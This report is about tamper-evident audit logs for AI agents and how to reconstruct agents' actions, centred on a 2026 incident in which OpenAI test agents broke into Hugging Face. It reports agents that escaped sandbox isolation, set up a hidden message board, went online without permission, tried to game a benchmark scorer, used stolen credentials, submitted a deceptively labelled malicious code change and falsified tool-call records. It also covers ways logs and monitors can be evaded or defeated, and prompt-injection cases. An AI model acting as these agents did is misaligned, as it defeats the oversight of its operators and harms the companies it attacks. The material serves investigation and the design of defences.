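The operator could try to hide B's deletion by editing C's correlation event to name A instead. But the event is part of C's chain, so every later hash in C would change, including the last one. A reader with an independent copy of the original last hash, f617, would notice. Without such a copy, the link reveals the deletion only if whoever deleted B couldn't also rewrite C. If B's correlation event contains A's last hash, f617 depends on all three sessions, so an independent copy of it lets a reader detect changes to any of them.

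Deleting C, the latest session, leaves no trace in the other logs because none of them refers to it. The same is true if the operator deletes both B and C. To detect either deletion, the reader needs a witness, a party outside the operator's control that holds the number of records and the latest hash.

| Deleted log | Separate chains | Chains joined by correlation events | Joined chains and an up-to-date witness |
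|---|---|---|---|
| A | No sign | B refers to a missing log | Deletion shows |
| B | No sign | C refers to a missing log | Deletion shows |
| C | No sign | No sign | Deletion shows |
| B and C | No sign | No sign | Deletion shows |

The witness has to be up to date. If it last recorded the log before C began, its values still match A and B, and a reader can't tell that C was deleted. A harness can avoid this by registering each new session with the witness before the agent acts. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme includes a similar step, in which the untrusted machine sends the starting key to the trusted one, so nobody can later delete the whole log and pretend it never existed.

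When sessions fork, the witness needs the latest hash of every branch. If sessions C and D both continue B, neither contains the other's hash, so somebody could delete D and C would still pass every check.

Schneier and Kelsey also described linking the logs of different machines. One machine sends its latest hash to a second, which records it in its own log. Anyone who changes the first log must then also change the second to avoid detection. A correlation event links the logs of successive runs of one task in the same way.

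### What a witness can and can't establish

*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, records an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals in a hash chain. Its documentation distinguishes integrity (nobody edited or reordered the records) from completeness (no records are missing). An operator who holds the only copy of a chain can delete the records of a bad day and recompute the rest of the chain, or never write those records. The log will pass the integrity check in both cases.

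The package can periodically send a witness the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness receives these values for 500 records on Monday, Friday's log must still contain those records, with the same hash at position 500. The witness never sees the contents of the records, so a company can use a witness without exposing customer data.

The package then gives a "completeness verdict", which covers only records that existed when the witness last received an update. A witness can't detect that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. The reader also has to trust whoever runs the witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. This argument is sound, but Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he plans to fund the project by selling an independent witness service.

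In *The Agent Record*, each witness fetches the log's latest signed root and asks for proof that it extends the last root the witness saw. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its own signature and publishes the result where the log's operator can't change it. The one service that runs this system does this every five minutes.

A witness's first signature on a log is weak evidence because the witness has no earlier root to compare with the current one. An operator who had just rewritten the log could get one too. The draft therefore forbids software from treating a log as "witnessed" on the basis of a first signature alone. If every session had a separate log, each resumed run would start with another first signature. The draft avoids this by keeping one continuous log per agent.

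Several witnesses can also make it harder for an operator to show different logs to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, adopts a method in which a group of independent witnesses signs each root before a reader accepts it. To get two conflicting logs accepted, the operator would need enough of the witnesses to sign both.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public record of the roots. It intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts:

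- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used
- the versions of the software
- for work handed over by another agent, who requested it and with what authority

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its format varies between providers and some providers may forbid logging it. None of the eight parts identifies an earlier run of the same task. The part on handovers comes closest, as it includes the hash of the event in the requesting agent's log.

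The system chains the events and puts every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then joins each tree's root, *Mₜ*, to the previous batch's published value:

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ∥ *Rₜ₋₁*)

It publishes *Rₜ* on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The events stay with the operator, each encrypted with its own key. An auditor who needs three events can receive their keys and check those events against the ledger without seeing the rest.

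#### Detecting tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 tool calls, including file changes, database queries and approvals. In the largest log, they tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They compared versions of the system, each with more protections switched on than the last.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published roots added |
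|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions, hence the 90 per cent, but missed the change to the last event because no later event holds its hash. The percentage depends on how many positions are tested, but the last event is unprotected in any case, and an intruder has good reason to target the newest events.

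The Merkle tree detected changes to the last event because the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, leaving none incomplete. A crashed run will usually stop partway through a batch. The first refund run, with its 52 records, would have crashed before filling one, so the ledger would hold nothing from it. Smaller batches would leave fewer events out of the ledger but require more writes to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting the removal of a log's latest events after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

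#### Searching the log

The researchers then planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the evidence. In one scenario, a malicious instruction hidden in a document led the agent to take a harmful action. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 events, and a search for the agent's handover of work returned 13. Only one event in each set was correct. Searching the system's structured fields returned only the correct event in both cases.

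This is good evidence that structured fields help, but not that the cryptography does, since an ordinary database with the same fields could give the same answers. Bindschaedler and colleagues also chose the questions themselves and compared their system only with a plain text log.

Every version of the log contained enough information to settle a dispute between two organisations, but only the version with published roots let an outsider check it without trusting either organisation's key or server.

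#### Cost

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch. In a real deployment, the system could prepare and send the root in the background. A replay of five real coding tasks, with 38 events in total, showed a similar pattern.

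Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent takes one action per second, a new root appears every 100 seconds. Cutting the batches from 100 events to ten shortens the interval to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. These estimates assume that network fees and the price of Ethereum's currency stay fixed.

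Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that blocks rewriting is enough for internal audits, and that a witness service may be cheaper when both sides have already agreed on one. They didn't test those alternatives against their own system.

#### Limits

The system can't detect an action that bypasses the recorder, and the log alone can't show that someone suppressed an event before its batch was complete. After a full break-in, new entries may be false. If the operator loses the stored events, the ledger shows only that a log once existed. The recorder doesn't capture what happens inside the model or what agents tell each other through other channels. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working without new roots. A dishonest operator can also delay publishing them, so someone outside the company has to watch for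 delays.

### Why the recorder should be separate from the agent

A hash chain preserves whatever the recorder writes, including false entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of an agent's harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure is expected because the chain has nothing to compare the harness's records with.

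Sharif's draft lets agents write their own logs only at the two lowest trust levels and recommends an independent recorder at higher levels. The recorder can be a gateway that every request passes through or a separate monitoring program, and it should sign records with its own key. For stronger protection, the draft recommends keeping a searchable copy of the log for daily work and an append-only copy controlled by a compliance team or outside auditor. Software should compare the two copies hourly or daily.

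*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and handovers of work. Each recorder numbers everything that passes through it, so deleting a record later leaves a gap in the numbering. There is no gap if an action never passed through a recorder, because it was never numbered.

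Even an honest, separate recorder can miss actions taken through unlogged channels. If an agent runs a script, the recorder may log the command but not the emails that the script sends. The operator can reduce this risk by blocking all network traffic that doesn't go through the gateway. But the operator controls that block, so a reader outside the company has to trust that it was in place.

Moving the recorder to another of the operator's machines protects it from a compromised agent or harness, but not from the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs in general. One possible remedy is to run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A customer could then check that the operator hadn't modified the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave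 this remedy for future work, and warn that a stolen key or a way to bypass the gateway would still defeat it.

Someone who takes over the harness before session C starts can also make it write a false correlation event that names A as C's predecessor and leaves out B. The chain will preserve that false claim, but a reader can detect it if an independent recorder logged the start of B.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* distinguishes proving a breach from proving compliance. An auditor can prove a breach with just one authenticated action and a complete list of what the agent had permission to do. Proving compliance requires independent records that would show any forbidden action, because an operator could have left such an action out of the log. For the refunds, the payment company's statement could provide this record. If it lists 40 refunds and the linked logs contain the same 40, the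 auditor can rule out extra refunds from that account, but not from another account the agent could use.

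## What happened when investigators had to rebuild agents' actions from incomplete records?

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers then each tried to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face had only some of the agents' logs, and the outside researchers had transcripts without times for individual actions.

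Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and some also used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used this message board. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, mostly in the hope of learning how ExploitGym scored their work. About 700 took part in the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

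### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's own logs covered only what happened on its platform. The agents were working from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, which they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while it was fighting the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of what it did with those logs.

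Hugging Face first worked out which commands and benchmark submissions the sandbox logs recorded. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads, most of which the company deciphered with GLM-5.2, an open-weight AI model. Hugging Face then matched the actions to its platform logs, including those of the servers that process datasets. The resulting timeline covered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

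Matching the two sets of logs was useful because each had information the other lacked. The sandbox logs recorded what an agent had tried to do but not always whether it had worked, while the platform logs recorded the effect but not what had led to it. A matched pair is a little like an intent and its result in a well-kept audit log, except that Hugging Face had to find the pairs afterwards.

About 28 per cent of the 17,600 actions took place before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and these were mostly preparation. A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows 3,779 of them on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

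On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already described a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read all of it, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which avoided the filters and kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

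#### What it could not recover

The retrieved logs were incomplete, and some payloads remained encrypted. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents sometimes using its package store or public web services, instead of the sandbox, to reach Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have had only its own side of those exchanges.

The logs also made it hard to tell how many agents were involved. The first disclosure describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but the later summary refers throughout to "the agent". Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the attack. Many of them sent commands through the same sandbox, so an investigator who told agents apart by the machine they used would have attributed their work to a single agent.

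Hugging Face also inferred a motive, believing that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The scorer was the main interest for about 60 per cent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels in detail, but the figures suggest that Hugging Face was partly right.

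Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, but that finding is limited by the logs it was based on. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of any sign of bulk extraction in the logs doesn't prove that no data left the company.

### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

For a week after the attack, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

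On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in to its own systems.

The matching credential was a strong clue, but two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen one. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where the agents kept their files. The companies' logs shared no task or run identifier, so the companies joined their records using these three matches, which the agents had happened to leave on both sides.

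OpenAI had earlier pieces of evidence that it could have connected to each other. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, the store went down under heavy use by agents, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

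According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance when the store went down, even though the earlier findings were in the company's records. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is easier to catch an incident one already knows about.

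### The first transcripts held less than a third of the activity

After disclosing its role on 21 July, OpenAI invited in researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board's format. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning and tool calls and were often millions of tokens long.

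At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. To test how much this set covered, the investigators drew 100 random text messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six.

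A sample of 15 was too small to give a reliable percentage, and a better search had doubled the result, so OpenAI repeated the test on 2,000 messages. About 300 of them were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25 per cent of those to the 285 transcripts. The search would have missed a few authors, so the true figure was probably nearer 30 per cent.

The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with what they had, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. After its own test confirmed how much was missing, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts. It found these through a simple search for the message board's name in all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. The new set partly overlapped with the first, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

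The extra transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. The name PHASEONE kept appearing on the message board, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was part of the names of two agents, one that had started the board and another that later handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators also hadn't known whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. With most of the posting agents' transcripts available, they found that it usually did.

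The investigators learned only from the fuller set that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls, apparently all from small tests.

A search for signs of intrusion probably finds agents that carried out the break-in more readily than those that organised other work, so the first set may have been unrepresentative as well as small. Its size alone would have justified caution, but the investigators could measure the gap only because they had the message board as a separate record.

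### Rebuilding the times

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover those with the time and computing power available. As a result, the investigators could follow one agent's actions in order but couldn't tell when they happened relative to another agent's.

They solved this by looking for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date or received a web page whose header included the time. A program collected these readings and discarded any that contradicted the order of the transcript or its start and end times. Many of the readings existed only because agents had got onto the internet without permission, so the method might work less well on agents that had stayed in their sandboxes.

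For actions between two clock readings, the investigators assumed that every entry in the transcript took the same amount of time. If the agent saw time *t*₁ at entry *m*₁ and time *t*₂ at entry *m*₂, the estimated time of an entry *m* between them is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. But if entry 210 was a program that took 20 minutes to run, and the other 59 entries split the remaining ten minutes equally, entry 220 would have happened at about 10:23, 13 minutes later than estimated.

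Interpolation needs a clock reading on each side, so the investigators could not use it before the first reading or after the last. If at least four nearby readings fit a straight line well, they extended the line. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

#### How accurate were they?

To test the method, the investigators hid one known clock reading at a time and estimated it from the readings around it, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Of the estimates, 90 per cent were within about a minute of the hidden reading and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes.

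These figures overstate how well the method works, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. Clock readings tend to come in clusters, because an agent that checks the time once often does so again soon. When the test hides one reading in a cluster, others are usually close by, which makes the hidden time easy to estimate. But most of the actions that need a time may lie in the long gaps between clusters, where the test has few readings to hide. The test also leaves out the stretches before an agent's first reading and after its last.

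A smaller test avoided part of this problem. The investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 tool calls. Ten of these were clock readings, and the investigators' extracted times for them were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. For a typical action, it is therefore safer to assume an error of up to a few minutes than one of 12 seconds, although ten actions are too few to show much about rare large errors. Wijk and colleagues expect some estimates to be off by hours.

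OpenAI's report allows a rough comparison for three important events.

| Event | Time in OpenAI's report (UTC) | Time in Wijk and colleagues' report (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns its internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

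The close agreement is reassuring but may not be independent confirmation, because Wijk and colleagues used both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

An error of a few minutes matters little for establishing which day the agents turned to Hugging Face, but much more for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. On 11 July, two agents independently developed new techniques for the same project within hours of each other, and the first agent published its work within 30 minutes of the second's success. With so short a gap, a time estimated from a sparse part of a transcript could easily reverse the order. In another case, an event seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators thought that the time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the AI model had misread the event.

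### How complete were the 1,300 transcripts?

The investigators repeated their message test on the fuller set. They drew another random sample of 100 text messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that produced each one. If its first search failed, it had to try other methods.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it could identify the agent, or the agent whose script had posted the message, but not the action. It found no author for the last one. (The categories in the published breakdown add up to 101, so one message may appear twice.)

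Because 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the set, Wijk and colleagues concluded that these agents produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The 93 traced actions suggest that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of that activity, because even the agents in the set have gaps in their transcripts. Both estimates are somewhat uncertain because of the sample size. With one failure in 100, as much as 5 per cent of the messages could come from agents outside the set. The result of 93 is consistent with a true figure from about 86 to 97 per cent.

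The test also covers only activity that left a message on the board, so it misses agents that worked silently or used another channel. The investigators knew of several other channels, including files that agents shared through outside services, but their searches suggested that these carried only a small part of the traffic.

The board was itself a record that agents might have changed. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained wide access to the systems it ran on. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed. They had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't rule out later changes.

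#### Transcripts that end too soon

Three of the untraced messages came 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their agents' transcripts ended. The last came from a small program that the agent had left running in the background. The agent may still have been working, in which case the end of its transcript is missing. Or it may have finished while its container, and the program in it, kept running.

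A similar question arose when a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important organisers of the attack, stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspected that an outside process had killed them, since the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together. But the investigators hadn't examined the ends of those transcripts and didn't know the reason. The reason matters for the account of the attack because activity fell sharply from then on, more than a day before Hugging Face locked the agents out.

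#### What the resets erased

A container reset explained two of the 100 messages, both written by the same agent before the reset. The reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent actions from the transcript and from the text the model was working from, but the messages stayed on the board. When the agent came across them later, it reasoned about having apparently sent messages that it didn't remember sending.

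Anyone who read only this agent's transcript would have thought it was continuous, and only the message board showed that something was missing. Asking the model what it had done would not have filled the gap, because it had lost the same stretch of history as the investigators.

The investigators estimated the total loss from the resets whose length they could work out fairly confidently. Assuming the other resets were similar, they calculated that agents had lost 7.5 per cent of their running time after finding the board. They thought this overstated the loss of actual activity, which they put at 3 to 4 per cent. The reasons for the lower figure are redacted, so readers can't check the adjustment. The lower figure is at least compatible with the message test, in which 2 of the 100 messages fell in erased stretches.

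The gaps may also be larger at particular times than the average of 3 to 4 per cent. The resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Some of the missing activity may therefore come from the hours just before the break-in, which are among the most interesting to an investigator.

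### Relying on AI analysts

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. In twelve searches, the model read every transcript and picked out entries that showed a particular kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. Other agents then followed up these entries and wrote reports on them.

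Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents went on to alert a human.

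The model's judgement was also a problem. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst reported the proposal without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

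This is especially awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators didn't notice any analyst lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Using a model from another company might have reduced the risk of lying, though not the ordinary mistakes.

People could check only a small part of the work. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and for some of the twelve searches the investigators did not have time to read many of the results. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no human team could have covered so much material in the time available.

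The report's findings are therefore not equally reliable. The time estimates were tested against exact times from OpenAI, and anyone with the data can confirm a traced message by looking at the action that wrote it. The findings about motives and deception depend more on the model's judgement. Even a simple count can be hard to settle. The investigators say the agent that found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July had two that worked, while OpenAI's report says it had 14.

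### What would better records have changed?

If every action had been timestamped, the investigators would not have needed to estimate times. The harness could have recorded the timestamps with almost no overhead. Only nearly simultaneous actions would still have been hard to put in order.

Correlation events would have helped most with the resets. If the harness had written one after each reset, naming the restored state and the last record before the reset, the investigators could have listed every gap instead of estimating the total from a sample. To preserve the record of the erased actions, the harness would also have had to store its log outside the part of the system that the reset rolled back.

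| Difficulty | Timestamps on every action | Correlation events after resets and restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Putting different agents' actions in order | Solve it, apart from very close actions | Help only where one run continues another |
| Finding gaps left by resets | Show a jump in time, but not its cause | Solve it |
| Recovering erased actions | No help | No help without a separate copy of the log |
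| Learning why 12 July's runs stopped | Show when each stopped | No help if no later run follows |
| Choosing which transcripts to read | Narrow the dates | Little help |
| Joining OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records | Help to confirm a match | No help across the two companies |
| Judging motives and checking AI analysts | No help | No help |

The runs that stopped on 12 July had no closing record. Most of these agents had no successor to write a correlation event, but a separate monitoring program could have recorded whether each run had finished, exhausted its budget or been killed.

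A shared task identifier wouldn't have picked out the right transcripts either. If OpenAI had given every ExploitGym run the same label, searching for it would have returned tens of thousands of transcripts, of which about 1,200 mattered. Those agents had the message board in common, which OpenAI had not planned for, so the investigators would still have needed to search for the board's name. Better links also wouldn't have exposed the falsified tool calls.

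Investigators would still have had to use clues to match the two companies' records, because an intruder has no reason to send its victim a run identifier. OpenAI could have set its network gateway to attach one to outgoing requests, but the agents had found ways around the intended network controls.

The hardest links to record were those the agents made themselves. The agent that started the message board had little budget left when another agent with the same task appeared, so it passed on its notes and unfinished research. The second agent read them, thanked its "predecessor" and continued the work. For most purposes this was a resumed task, but OpenAI's harness had started the two runs separately, so a correct correlation event for the second run would have listed its predecessor as "none".

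Something similar happened on 19 July, across two evaluations and two models. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. No harness had restarted anything, so to connect the two runs, the log would have had to record what each agent read from shared storage and which run had written it.

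## How much do better records help in experiments?

Most experiments on agent logs leave the log unchanged and measure how well a program can find the step that went wrong. Scores have risen a lot since 2025 because programs have become better at reading logs. The few experiments that change what the log contains are better evidence of what fuller records would add.

### Finding the faulty step in ordinary logs

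Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains logs of 184 tasks that teams of agents failed. In each log, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), 126 of the logs, averaging 8.7 steps, come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and the other 58, averaging 51.6 steps, come from teams that people designed.

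In one task, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16, the decisive step, another agent misread the table and left out a film. The team did not give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods found the decisive step in 14.2 per cent of cases. A fixed guess would have done about as well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always choosing the first step was right for 15.9 per cent of the algorithm-generated logs, and always choosing the last step was right for 12.1 per cent of the others. Across all the logs, these guesses were right about 15 per cent of the time.

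*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7 per cent on all 184 logs. It has a language model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows errors along those connections. On the algorithm-generated logs alone, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent with Anthropic's Opus-5 model. The best result on the hand-designed teams is lower, at 33.3 per cent. It comes from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small program on the internal activity of a language model as it read the logs.

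Finding the decisive step in a long log is still very hard. Deng and colleagues' method found it in only 17.2 per cent of logs with 33 to 130 steps, and many agent tasks are longer than that. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, the median log length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps, depending on the source.

The answer key is also less certain for long logs. When two people marked the same log for that benchmark, they agreed on the exact step only 40.3 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues' score on Who&When rises from 52.7 to 71.7 per cent if an answer within three steps counts as correct. An investigator can use an answer that close to decide where to look, but not to assign blame when neighbouring steps belong to different agents.

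TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, has 148 logs in which people marked 841 errors. A program has to give the place and type of each error. The best early model got both right for 18.3 per cent of the errors it reported in research tasks and 5.0 per cent in coding tasks. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, raised these figures to 61.6 and 63.8 per cent by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately. When the same model read each log all at once, it scored 14.6 and 1.4 per cent.

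Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their score counts how many of the reported errors are correct, so a program can score well while missing many errors. They found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. In one log, an agent made the same malformed tool call several times, and the annotators sometimes assigned the error to the tool's step and sometimes to the model's.

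All these gains came from reading unchanged logs better, so poor reading was a large part of the early problem. But better reading cannot recover an approval that was never logged.

### What a monitor does without approvals and timestamps

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether a program could check agents' actions against written rules. They took recordings from three public security benchmarks and passed them through MonPoly, an existing tool that compares a sequence of events with rules in formal logic. One of their five rules was

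□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

Under this rule, somebody must have approved every destructive action before the agent took it. The other rules required prior approval for payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing devices or settings.

The recordings rarely contained what the rules needed. Approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, in 6 of the 483 attacks from STAC, and in 2 of the 571 records from R-Judge. None of the three benchmarks recorded real times. If a log never contains approvals, a rule that flags "a payment without approval" flags every payment, so the monitor was only detecting risky types of action.

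It flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of those in STAC, but it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because an agent working for a bank customer routinely makes payments.

Better logging alone wouldn't have fixed this, because in AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same check on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shopping tasks in which agents must ask before changing anything. They found explicit permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recordings. All four are benchmarks, so these figures don't measure how often companies' own logs contain approvals.

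Kekatos and colleagues also measured the effect of adding one more piece of information: whether the account being paid is familiar. A harmless banking run and an attack can contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account that appears only in an email. A rule that flagged only payments to unfamiliar accounts cut the number of harmless runs flagged from 11 of 25 to 6, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

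An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which reversed the verdict in 94 per cent of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then had the monitor trust an account only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. The planted line then failed in every run, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The two versions gave identical results on logs without planted lines, so testing only on those logs would not have shown the value of linking each answer to its request.

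### What Shah and Kathrotia record

Shah and Kathrotia changed the record itself by having their harness write an entry each time information moves from one part of an agent's state to another. They distinguish eight types of transfer.

| Transfer | Main contents of the record | Example of a fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (text or images from outside) | Source, hash, and labels for trust and sensitivity | An instruction hidden in a web page |
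| Context assembly | Hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | A security rule that no control enforces |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and where to find the full transcript | A lost instruction |
| Memory write | Source text, writer, and a label for its authority | Unverified text stored as fact |
| Consolidation (merging of memories) | Source entries, authority label, and entries replaced | A note that has lost its limits |
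| Action | Tool, arguments, sources of the input, and how often the agent has used the approval | A repeated payment |
| Rollback | Restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and completed side effects | An out-of-date cache |
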